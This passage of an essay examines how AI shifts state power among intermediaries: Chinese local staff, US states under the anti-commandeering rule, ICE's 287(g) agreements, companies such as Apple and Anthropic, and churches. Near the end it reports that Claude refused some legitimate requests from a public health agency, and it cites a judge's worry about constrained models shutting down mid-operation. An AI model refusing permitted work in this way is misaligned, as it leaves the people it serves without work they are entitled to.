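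The third premise holds up better. Technology has made it less work to find an individual dissident and to check a local official's figures, but the Party has put most of the effort saved into supervising the bodies it already had. The earlier worked example allowed for this, since an intermediary can keep its place by giving up autonomy. In China, the centre can often demand that autonomy without offering anything in return.

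Technology also gives the centre only partial control over local intermediaries. The cities regained control of their pollution readings within a few years, and officials in Zhengzhou used a public-health system for their own purposes. This benefited local officials, but residents got dirtier air and a cancelled protest. Intermediaries can deceive the centre and still lack the independence to protect anyone from it.

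China could still move from capture to displacement. Its local staff are useful because they persuade people, notice things that nobody records and cost little. If AI could persuade and notice as well as they do, and as cheaply, most of the practical reasons to keep them would disappear. Until then, the Party has good reason to keep the neighbourhood committees and improve the apps they use.

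## The United States: federal power, states and cities

American states are far more independent than Chinese counties. They elect their own governors and raise their own taxes, and together with their cities they employ most of the country's police. The Bureau of Justice Statistics counted about 137,000 federal officers with arrest powers in 2020, while state and local forces had more than 700,000. A federal law can therefore go largely unenforced where local police ignore it. From the 1990s, for example, a growing number of states allowed people to sell marijuana while federal law still banned it, and federal agents could raid only a small share of the sellers. States can legally limit the federal government in this way by declining to help enforce its laws.

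### The right to refuse

The Supreme Court has held that the Constitution bars Congress from ordering a state government to make or enforce policy on its behalf, which lawyers call the anti-commandeering rule. Congress can still make rules for people and companies, and it can pay states to cooperate. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court struck down a requirement that states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress wanted or take ownership of it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it ruled that Congress could not make local sheriffs and police chiefs check the backgrounds of people buying handguns. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it extended the rule to prohibitions, holding that Congress could ban sports betting directly but could not forbid New Jersey from legalising it.

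Part of the Court's reasoning was about cost. In *Printz*, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that federal power would grow immeasurably if the federal government could use the police of all fifty states for free. In *Murphy*, Justice Samuel Alito added that having to pay for enforcement pressures Congress to consider whether a law is worth the expense.

Both arguments lose force if enforcement becomes cheap. The rule stops the federal government from conscripting a state's officers, but not from sending its own or using software that makes officers unnecessary. Something like this happened after *Printz*. Congress had wanted the sheriffs' checks only until the FBI could build a computerised system, which usually gives gun dealers a result within minutes. That system opened in November 1998, seventeen months after the sheriffs won their case, and the federal government no longer needed them to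 run checks.

The federal government still needed the states' records for background checks on gun buyers. The student who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007 had passed the checks because Virginia had not sent the FBI the court order that disqualified him. Congress then offered grants to states that sent more records and threatened to cut other funds for those that did not. By then, states got more bargaining power from controlling these records than from controlling their sheriffs.

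The anti-commandeering rule protects state records less clearly than state officers. The majority in *Printz* left open whether Congress could require states only to hand over information, and in *Reno v. Condon* (2000) the Court upheld a federal law on what states may do with drivers' records. If AI makes the federal government depend less on local officers and more on data, states will have a weaker constitutional basis for refusing to cooperate.

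### Immigration enforcement and local police

Immigration is a good test of whether this is happening, because the Trump administration wants to enforce the law throughout the country and has the money for software and staff. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, already uses a good deal of AI. In April 2025 it gave the data company Palantir a contract of about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officers choose whom to arrest and track who has left. According to the news site 404 Media, another Palantir tool, ELITE, maps possible targets and scores how likely each address is to be current. The Mobile Fortify app lets an officer photograph someone's face in the street and search government databases for a match. This is well short of the perfect enforcement that Rozenshtein imagines, because officers still have to make each arrest.

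ICE is signing many more agreements with local police, which it probably would not do if software were already replacing them. Section 287(g) of the immigration law, which Congress added in 1996, lets ICE delegate some of its powers to state and local officers. There were 135 such agreements in January 2025 and about 1,000 that September (Kocher, *ICE's 287(g) Enforcement Program Reaches 1,000 Active Agreements Across 40 States*). Michigan Public (2026) put the number at 1,412 in mid-February 2026. By 15 June it was 1,959, according to ICE's *Delegation of Immigration Authority Section 287(g) INA* (2026). Some agencies have signed more than one agreement, so the number of agencies involved is smaller.

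The agreements have also changed in kind. Older ones mostly let jail staff question people already in custody or serve immigration warrants on them. Under the "task force model", officers on ordinary patrol can ask a driver about immigration status and detain anyone they suspect of being in the country illegally. More than 1,850 agencies had joined this model by 1 October 2026, according to *Force Multiplied* (Silveira and Rose, 2026), a report from FWD.us, which campaigns against the programme. Silveira and Rose estimate that ICE has deputised about 29,000 local officers, compared with the 11,600 deportation officers it employs. The local officers do immigration work alongside their normal jobs, so the comparison overstates their contribution. Even so, Silveira and Rose report that in some states local officers made over half of the immigration arrests in June and July.

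ICE also pays for this help. It recently announced a stipend of $60,000 a year for each deputised officer, and Silveira and Rose project that the programme will make at least $1.8 billion a year available to local forces. Four in five of the participating agencies serve places with fewer than 50,000 people, and these small forces deputise about half of their officers on average. A town with 20 officers could therefore receive $600,000 a year. After relying on that money in its budget for a few years, the town would find it hard to leave, even though it had joined voluntarily and the anti-commandeering rule still protected its right to refuse.

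A shortage of federal officers is one reason for the agreements, and avoiding public backlash is another. In January 2026 federal agents killed two people, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, during an operation in Minneapolis, and the public was outraged. Trump then replaced the homeland security secretary with Markwayne Mullin, who promised more cooperation with local police and less backlash. Villagran (2026) reports in *Inside the ‘Shadow Surge’ Driving ICE Arrests to New Heights* that enforcement then became less visible but expanded. Arrests more than doubled from a year earlier in 15 states and Washington, D.C., and ICE made nearly 51,000 in August, a record. A traffic stop by a familiar highway patrol attracts less attention than masked agents getting out of a rented truck. Local police make it easier to overcome resistance as well as to find people, much as neighbourhood committees did in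 China's lockdowns. It is unclear how many of the additional arrests the agreements produced, because the government does not consistently say which officers made them.

The rise in agreements is therefore evidence against displacement so far, and fits capture better. In November 2025, 404 Media reported that the government had released a face-recognition app, Mobile Identify, for local officers working under 287(g). With an app like this, an officer scans a face and federal software determines whether the person may be of interest to ICE. Mastrorocco and Teso found a similar pattern in the railway age, when Washington delegated more to local managers once it could check their work. Better software can make local officers more useful to the federal government while leaving them less to decide.

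Some states have used their right to refuse. ICE counts seven that barred their agencies from signing agreements, according to Straight Arrow News' *Does your state partner with ICE?*, and Maryland's legislature was considering a ban. California Insider's *Blue States Terminate ICE Agreements Amid Pressure on Agency* quotes a report that Illinois, New York and Oregon held arrests down by limiting cooperation and keeping agents out of parts of public buildings. But refusal does not stop enforcement, and Villagran found that arrests rose in nearly every state. If arrests start to rise as fast in states that refuse as in those that help, that will suggest ICE can manage without local police.

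Cities have less protection than states because the anti-commandeering rule limits what Washington can demand of a state or its cities, but not what a state can demand of its own cities. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has in effect required local forces to sign agreements with ICE, and Michigan Public reports that the government credits operations in Florida with 40,000 arrests. A police chief in Miami who would rather not take part can appeal only to the state that gave the order. Illinois, by contrast, bars sheriffs from signing such agreements even if they want to help ICE.

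### Federal databases and state records

The federal government has also been linking its own databases and asking states for theirs. The most important example is SAVE, a 1986 system that let agencies check whether an immigrant qualified for public benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, connected it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states check many people at once. A state uploads each voter's name with a date of birth or Social Security number. The system looks for a match and reports whether the person is a citizen. If it cannot confirm citizenship, the state has to ask the voter for proof.

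By September 2026 the new version had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and marked 28,635 of them, about one in 2,300, as possible noncitizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Some of those people were citizens. Social Security files are often out of date for people who became citizens after they got their number. Another agency's files may show their citizenship, so these errors give officials a reason to connect still more databases.

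A federal judge blocked the new system in June 2026 because she found it broke privacy laws. In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court let it run again while the case continues. The majority relied on section 1373, a 1996 law that bars anyone from restricting the exchange of citizenship information with the department, "notwithstanding any other provision of Federal, State, or local law". The majority thought this section probably overrides the privacy laws. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, read it as a limit on officials and agencies, not on Congress's other laws. The majority replied that an official who invokes a privacy law to refuse a request is restricting the exchange.

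The decision is provisional, and it concerned federal records and states that wanted to use the system. It did not settle whether Congress can apply section 1373 to a state that refuses to share its own information. That question again involves the anti-commandeering rule, and lower courts have disagreed on the answer since *Murphy*.

States that refused to hand over their voter rolls have done much better in court. In 2025 the Justice Department asked almost every state for its complete roll, including confidential details such as driver's licence numbers. At least 18 Republican-led states complied in some form, according to Knutson (2026), *Trump is building a national voter registry, threatening state control of elections*, an article from the voting-rights outlet Democracy Docket. The department then sued 30 other states and Washington, D.C. As of mid-October 2026 it had lost all 26 cases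 decided in district court. It also lost its appeal in the Michigan case, according to Harding (2026), *Trump admin loses again in bid for Michigan voter rolls*.

The reasons for these defeats were not especially partisan. ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump’s DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026) shows that 12 of the 26 district judges were Republican appointees, including eight appointed by Trump. The first seven suits relied on federal election laws that require states to keep accurate rolls but give the federal government limited power to enforce that requirement. The next 19 relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1960, which lets the attorney general inspect certain election records. Judges held that the act covers documents such as registration forms, not lists that the state compiles itself, and that the government had not properly explained why it wanted the lists.

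Those are interpretations of statutes, so a future Congress could change the result by passing a clearer law. The Constitution makes states mainly responsible for running elections but lets Congress override many of their rules.

Court rulings on benefit records have been more mixed. In October 2025 a federal judge in California temporarily stopped the Agriculture Department from penalising states that withheld the records of people who received food aid. In December another judge there let immigration authorities use addresses and other basic details from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, but not medical information. States run Medicaid, but they could not easily withhold these records because they had already sent them to the federal health department so that it could pay its share of the bills.

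One state's refusal also does little for people in other states, and the federal government can build lists of its own. In March 2026 Trump ordered agencies to use SAVE and other records to list the adult citizens of each state. Knutson warns that the administration might use these lists to replace the states' own voter rolls. That would be full displacement, but it has not happened. States still decide who is on the rolls, and opponents are challenging the project in court.

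States can also resist in ways that do not depend on Washington needing them. A state that lost control of its voter roll would still have lawyers, a budget and the right to sue. Colorado's attorney general filed or joined 80 lawsuits against the administration between January 2025 and 8 September 2026, according to the office's *Defending Colorado*.

### The dispute over state AI laws

States and the federal government are also fighting over who should regulate AI companies. That is a separate question from how AI changes the federal system, and the two can turn out differently. California could keep its AI safety law for decades while federal agents learned to work without its police, and ICE could still depend on county sheriffs even if Congress overrode every state AI law. A state's AI law also does little to restrain federal agencies, because states generally cannot regulate the federal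 government. They can restrict government use of AI only by their own police and offices.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order. He told agencies to identify and challenge those he considered onerous, and linked some federal money, including broadband funds, to how states regulate AI (Ko and Stroud, *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House published a milder framework, promising to respect state powers over matters such as fraud and child safety, but left the order in place.

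Ko and Stroud call this "managed federalism", because states keep the right to legislate but have reasons not to use it. They cite an AI safety bill in Utah that failed after federal officials and industry opposed it, although a committee had approved it unanimously. They also cite a proposal in Arizona to label misleading AI-generated media, which lost momentum after the order. This evidence is thin, because bills fail for many reasons and Ko and Stroud were involved in early discussions of the Arizona proposal.

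Colorado is a stronger case for their view. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the suit. By July 2026 Colorado had repealed the law, although a new federal proposal still singled it out, as Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The suit may have hastened the repeal, but the law also had many critics within Colorado. In August the department also supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). This support is hard to reconcile with the framework's promise about traditional state powers.

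Despite the order, other states were increasingly regulating AI six months later, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports. Ko and Stroud object that the number of laws proves little, since the order may have deterred mainly the laws aimed at the largest developers. But several big states have passed such laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, two months after Ko and Stroud's article. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require such developers to undergo annual independent audits, which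 will begin in 2028.

There is a good case for replacing these laws with national ones. A company usually offers the same model in every state, so a strict rule in California can affect people in Ohio who have no vote there. A small developer may be able to afford lawyers for one set of rules but not for fifty. Rubenstein, in *Federalism & Algorithms*, favours letting states act but accepts that a unified approach has appeal. He objects that Americans do not agree on what national rules should achieve, and until they do, he prefers that no single institution control the outcome. The existing state laws are fairly similar, which reduces the burden on companies, although a developer must still meet two different deadlines for reporting the same accident.

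Who makes the national rule matters as well as what it contains. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Under *Murphy*, a federal law is more likely to survive a legal challenge if it replaces state laws with rules for companies than if it simply tells states not to legislate. States would lose some power under such a bill, but their representatives would have voted on it. The loss would also not be a result of AI making government cheaper. Congress has overridden state laws on railways, medicines and aircraft in much the same way.

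### When federal power protects people from states

States have used their independence both to shelter people and to oppress them. In the 1840s, after the Supreme Court ruled that they could, several northern states barred their officials from helping to capture people who had escaped from slavery. This protected people until 1850, when Congress gave the work to federal commissioners, who could order bystanders to help.

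A century later the roles were reversed. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took control of the Guard and sent in the army to escort the students. Southern officials also destroyed or withheld registration records that would have shown how they kept Black citizens from voting. Congress passed the records provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1960 to stop this. The Justice Department has recently cited that provision in its demands for voter rolls.

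Inspecting records was not enough, so the Voting Rights Act of 1965 allowed federal examiners to go into counties and register voters themselves. This was direct rule, and it took over one of the local registrars' main tasks. The share of Black adults in Mississippi who were registered rose from about 7% before the act to about 60% in 1967. The act's suspension of literacy tests also contributed, as did civil-rights groups and Black churches, which persuaded people to register despite threats to their jobs and lives. Local officials had the information, staff and authority that make an intermediary strong, and they had used all three against the people they governed. If software had let Washington register those voters from a distance in 1955, many of them would have been able to vote a decade earlier.

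The 287(g) programme has a history of local abuse. Federal investigators found evidence of racial profiling by sheriffs' offices in Maricopa County, Arizona, and Alamance County, North Carolina, both of which had used the task force model. The government ended that model in 2012 and revived it in January 2025. In 2012 residents could seek federal protection from a sheriff who misused federal powers. But where the state, the sheriff and the federal government all want more arrests, a driver stopped unfairly by a deputised officer has to rely mainly on the courts.

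## Companies as agents, shields and rivals of the state

The anti-commandeering rule protects states and cities, not companies. After *Printz*, for example, Congress could still require gun shops to request background checks. When a state resists, the federal government can therefore often turn to a company, which may hold better records.

A company can act as the state's agent by collecting tax or reporting on its customers. It can be a shield when it holds something the state wants and makes it harder for the state to get. It can be a rival when it sets its own rules for people who cannot easily leave. One bank may play all three roles in a week by reporting one customer's cash deposit, insisting on a subpoena before handing over another's statements, and closing a third's account.

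### Employers as tax collectors

*Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2012) points out that most tax in rich countries reaches the treasury through employers, banks and investment funds. Enforcement works very well where these companies report what they pay people, and badly where they do not. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that people leave about 1% of income off their tax returns when employers report it and withhold tax, compared with about 55% when nobody else reports it.

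A firm and its workers could agree to declare half of each wage to the government and share the tax they save. Kleven and colleagues use a model to explain why large firms rarely do this. A firm with many employees and complicated work needs accurate records that many people inside it use. Any one of those people can reveal the true wages to the government, by accident or on purpose.

If each worker has a 1% chance of revealing the firm's tax evasion in a given year, a firm with 5 workers will keep its secret that year 95% of the time, and a firm with 500 less than 1% of the time. Rewards for informers make collusion harder still. If *n* workers each evade tax of *t*, and an informer gets a tenth of what the government recovers, informing pays *nt*/10. The firm would have to offer every worker that much to stay quiet, or *n*²*t*/10 in total. It has only *nt* to share, so the agreement fails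 once there are more than ten workers.

In the published version, Kleven and colleagues add this to a model of economic growth in which firms get larger as a country develops. The model helps explain why richer countries can collect more tax. The employer is an unusually good agent here because its own staff monitor it, whereas a king had to pay inspectors to watch his governor.

Even with AI, the state would find it hard to do without these reports. Software can estimate the rent of a house in Dakar from satellite data, but two neighbours in identical houses may earn very different wages. The state could instead track wages as they arrive in bank accounts, but it would then depend on banks. The state is more likely to want the same records from employers sooner and in more detail. Since 2013 British employers have had to report pay on or before each payday instead of once a year. AI makes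 such data more useful because it can check every payslip against every bank transfer. The treasury would then rely more on employers for data, but employers would have less room to decide what to report.

AI could also weaken the mechanism in the model. If a company replaces 500 employees with software, the five who remain may be able to keep a secret, and there will be few wages to report. The treasury would have to tax the company's profits and look for other records of its activity, perhaps from the cloud provider that runs its AI.

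### Banks and platforms that police their customers

American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 and any payment they find suspicious. In the 2023 financial year, they and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity. The law forbids them to tell the customer about these reports. It also protects a bank from lawsuits over a mistaken report. But a bank that misses money laundering can face large penalties, such as the roughly $3 billion TD Bank agreed to pay in 2024. A cautious bank will therefore report too many people and close the accounts of some who have done nothing wrong.

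Until recently, the number of reports banks filed gave their customers some protection, because investigators had no time to read most of them closely. AI can read them all and connect a payment in one report to a name in another. The bank's duty to report stays the same, but each report exposes the customer to more scrutiny.

A company's independence can even extend the state's reach. US law requires online platforms to report images of child sexual abuse that they find, but does not require them to look. If the law required them to search, courts might treat the platforms as an arm of the government and demand a warrant for each search. Because the platforms search voluntarily, they can scan millions of private files that the police could not open without a warrant.

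### Apple and the FBI

Rozenshtein argues in *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) that government surveillance relies on the cooperation of companies, and that scholars had overlooked these companies as an important check on it. Companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook have commercial and ideological reasons to resist. They can insist on the correct legal procedure, fight demands in court, design products that make surveillance harder, and rally the public and Congress. When their resistance brings a secret request into court or the newspapers, it also gets attention from judges and legislators who would not otherwise have seen it.

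Apple used all of these methods in 2016. In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses at the passcode. On 16 February a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this limit, relying on a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders to help carry out their decisions. Apple refused and published a letter to its customers. The company argued that the government could not force it to write code that weakened its own product, and that the software would endanger other people's phones. The FBI replied that it wanted to open one phone, and that it had a warrant and the permission of the phone's owner, the attacker's employer.

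No court settled the argument. On 21 March, the day before a hearing, the government announced that an outside party had shown it another way into the phone, and a week later it dropped the case. A senator later said this method cost $900,000. Apple's encryption had not protected this phone, but it still protected nearly everyone else, because at that price the FBI could not open phones by the thousand. AI that finds software flaws could lower the price of breaking in, although Apple can use the same AI to find and fix those flaws first.

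Companies do not fight most government requests for user data. In one six-month period, Google received 16,823 requests about 33,709 accounts, and Twitter received 2,111 about 4,594, according to *Developments in the Law* (2018), a Harvard Law Review survey. Each company handed over at least some data for about 80% of them. Many of these requests were presumably lawful and narrow, so the figure does not show that the companies gave in too easily. But it does mean that companies shield users mostly through paperwork. Paperwork limits surveillance when an officer has to spend an afternoon on each request, but limits it less if AI can draft a thousand valid requests and read everything that comes back.

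### Data brokers and surveillance suppliers

A company such as Google might shield a person's location data by fighting a government demand for it, but the government can buy the data from someone else. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of a phone's location from the phone company. Several federal agencies have argued that they need no warrant for data that anyone can buy. For example, a weather app can sell its users' locations to a data broker, a company that gathers and resells personal information, and the broker can sell them to an agency. A 1986 privacy law restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but it mostly does not cover brokers.

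The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data, including data on Americans, and that its staff had searched the data on Americans without warrants five times in two and a half years. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate did not take it up.

The agency's five searches in two and a half years suggest that it had enough data. Its use of that data was limited by access rules and by the time analysts needed to interpret what they found. AI removes much of the second limit. A file of phone locations contains no names, but software can identify where each phone stays overnight, match the address to a person and add that person's purchases and posts. It can do this for everyone in the file, including people no analyst had any reason to look up. In a court brief, the civil-liberties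 groups ACLU and CDT (2026) describe how much data the defence department and other agencies already collect and warn about applying AI to it.

Other companies sell surveillance tools to governments. Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from social networks without the networks' permission, and sells police a search engine for faces. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments spyware that takes over phones. These firms have the opposite incentives to Apple's, because governments are their main customers and the people they help to watch pay them nothing. Companies can sometimes defend their users against these firms in court. WhatsApp sued NSO for hacking about 1,400 of its users, and in October 2025 a US judge permanently barred NSO from targeting the service.

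### Anthropic's dispute with the defence department

AI companies could become a new kind of shield, because a government that has bought the data still needs something to analyse it with. A dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested this in 2026. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

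Anthropic was a willing military supplier. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 it won an agreement with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

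On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to guard against sabotage and spying. He also raised the opposite possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws.

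The government's case starts from democratic accountability. Voters choose a president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress decides what surveillance is legal. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations and said that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. The government also worried that an officer in the middle of an operation couldn't wait for a supplier's approval. According to Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders had said that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

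Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be trusted with lethal decisions. On surveillance, the company argued that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law does not address. For example, if agencies can lawfully buy data on the movements of millions of Americans, a contract for all lawful uses allows them to analyse that data with Claude.

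The reply on surveillance is a persuasive criticism of the law, but it does not fully answer the government's objection. If the law is out of date, Congress ought to change it, and a company that may refuse uses it considers dangerous could also refuse uses that most voters want. Still, refusing to sell is very different from holding a veto when the buyer has other sellers. The government's objection would be much stronger if Anthropic were the only supplier, but its refusal would also protect people most in that case.

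Courts have split over the punishment. Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She noted that the department could choose another supplier, but held that it could not impose such broad penalties.

Challenges under the second law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during a military operation. The majority decided that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm. The judges looked at what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic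 does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at deception and subversion. She wrote that the majority's reading makes any contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, worries that ordinary licence terms could now count against a supplier.

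The two courts also seem to have had different dangers in mind. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Katsas was concerned about limits inside the model. Such limits have affected government work before. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged a more suitable version.

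Neither case is over, and for now only one of the two designations stands. The government's appeal against Lin's first order was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the other case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

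### How far one firm can refuse

Anthropic's refusal has not kept AI out of the department. Hegseth told the company in February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break. It said its terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance, but Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". At the end of August the department added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to a portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). As of September, it expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

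The refusal therefore caused a delay of about seven months. It also forced a public argument about a contract clause that might otherwise never have been debated publicly, and Rozenshtein thinks forcing such arguments is one of the ways intermediaries restrain surveillance. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to refuse to help with domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Anthropic says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which other firms will have noticed.

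A contractual limit is in any case a weaker shield than encryption. Apple's encryption worked whether or not the FBI kept its word. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its terms and could not see what the department asked Claude to do. Even if Hegseth had accepted the limits, the company would therefore have had to trust him to respect them.

A company can refuse more government demands while it is ahead of its competitors. Anthropic kept some bargaining power because its competitors had no equivalent to Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity skills. In April, while the government was defending the ban in court, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos. The National Security Agency and NASA began using the model around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited.

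### Companies that make the rules

Companies also exercise power over people without help from the state. In July 2025 the online game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many legal adult games because payment companies objected. No legislature had banned the games, and their makers could not appeal to a court. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay predicts that much monitoring will move into private hands, and Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI describes technology companies as now the highest level of power.

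American law has occasionally treated a company as a government. Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, Alabama, belonged to a shipbuilding company, which had a Jehovah's Witness arrested for handing out leaflets on its pavement. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Supreme Court ruled that a company that ran a town had to respect free speech there. Judges have since refused to extend this rule to online platforms, even though running a small business without a payment card or a search engine may be harder than moving out of a suburb.

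AI makes direct rule easier for companies as well as for states. Warehouse managers used to rely on foremen, who knew which workers were ill and which were idle and could go easy on either. In 2019 the news site The Verge reported that Amazon had dismissed about 300 workers for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year. Amazon's software tracked each worker and could generate warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input, which is Rozenshtein's perfect enforcement in a private workplace. Amazon said that supervisors could override the software.

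AI developers set rules too. The kind of usage policy that kept Claude out of domestic surveillance also determines what millions of ordinary customers can ask it to do, and the public health agency found that such policies can get in the way of legitimate work.

Governments can restrain such companies through competition law, labour law and rights of appeal. But a government strong enough to make a company treat its customers fairly may also be strong enough to punish it for protecting them. It is hard to design a power that can be used only for the first purpose. Lin's approach is one attempt. It lets the government regulate a company or stop buying from it, but not penalise it for its criticism.

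### When a company protects people

A company can afford to resist the government if most of its revenue comes from other customers. Apple sells phones to hundreds of millions of people and would lose little revenue if the FBI stopped buying from it. Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with Anthropic threatened this independence. Anthropic's court filings list Google and Amazon Web Services as affiliates, and both sell to the military, so a strictly enforced ban could have cut Anthropic off from its most important partners as well as from the government.

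A company that resists the state also needs the right to go to court, because its customers often lack that right. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional privacy interest in their bank's records about them. If the bank does not object to a government demand for those records, in many cases nobody else can. China's technology companies have the money to resist but no court that would reliably protect them.

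Competitors can make even a well-funded company's refusal useless by complying. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency asked the phone company Qwest for its customers' call records without a court order. Qwest doubted that the request was lawful and refused, but the agency got records from other phone companies. An agreement among suppliers to set the same limits would be more effective, but it might break competition law. A law that sets the limits for every supplier avoids both problems, though it depends on the same government that the limits are supposed to restrain.

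Finally, customers have to find out whether a company cooperated with the state. Apple's refusal was front-page news and good advertising, but few people could name a data broker. Customers of the phone companies that cooperated learned about the call records only in 2006, when USA Today reported the programme. Some sued, but in 2008 Congress gave phone companies immunity from lawsuits over their help with warrantless surveillance.

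## Churches and voluntary associations

Apple could fund its fight with the FBI from phone sales, but churches, unions and clubs depend on their members' time and donations. They can decline without any order from the state if people no longer need what they joined for.

When people can get an association's services elsewhere for nothing, its politics can weaken as well as its finances. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why. If a tenants' association wins lower rents, every tenant benefits, including those who never paid dues, so a self-interested tenant would leave the campaigning to the neighbours. Associations get round this by offering something that only members receive, such as help with forms. If tenants can get that help free elsewhere, the campaign loses its workers, even though tenants want lower rents as much as before.

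For decades, Finnish unions were closely tied to the funds that paid unemployment insurance, and most workers joined both together. In the early 1990s an independent fund began to offer the insurance without union membership. The share of workers in unions fell by more than ten percentage points in under ten years, although the government had not restricted the unions. The economists Petri Böckerman and Roope Uusitalo attribute about a quarter of the fall to changes in the workforce and most of the rest to the new fund.

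### Church charity and the New Deal

A government can also draw people away from an association by offering a better service. In 1926 American congregations spent more than $150 million on purposes beyond their own upkeep, while state and local governments together spent about $60 million on charity. Under President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, public aid grew more than sixfold between 1933 and 1939, and church charity shrank. In *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out during the Great Depression*, Gruber and Hungerman (2005) estimated how much of church charity's decline was caused by the rise in public spending, an effect called crowding out.

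The Depression itself could explain the pattern, since poor congregations give less and governments spend more where people are poor. Gruber and Hungerman therefore looked for differences in relief spending that had little to do with need. States tended to get more relief money if their representatives had served longer on the House Appropriations Committee, which controls federal spending. They compared church spending across states from 1929 to 1939, using the yearbooks of six large Protestant denominations. They then repeated the analysis using constitutional limits that made it harder for some states to pay their share of joint relief programmes, and found a somewhat larger effect.

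Each extra dollar of New Deal relief reduced church charity by about three cents. Poor people therefore gained far more from the government than they lost from the churches. But at the start of the period, churches gave only about ten cents for every dollar the New Deal eventually spent, so losing three cents meant a fall of 30%, enough to explain virtually all of the decline in church charity between 1933 and 1939.

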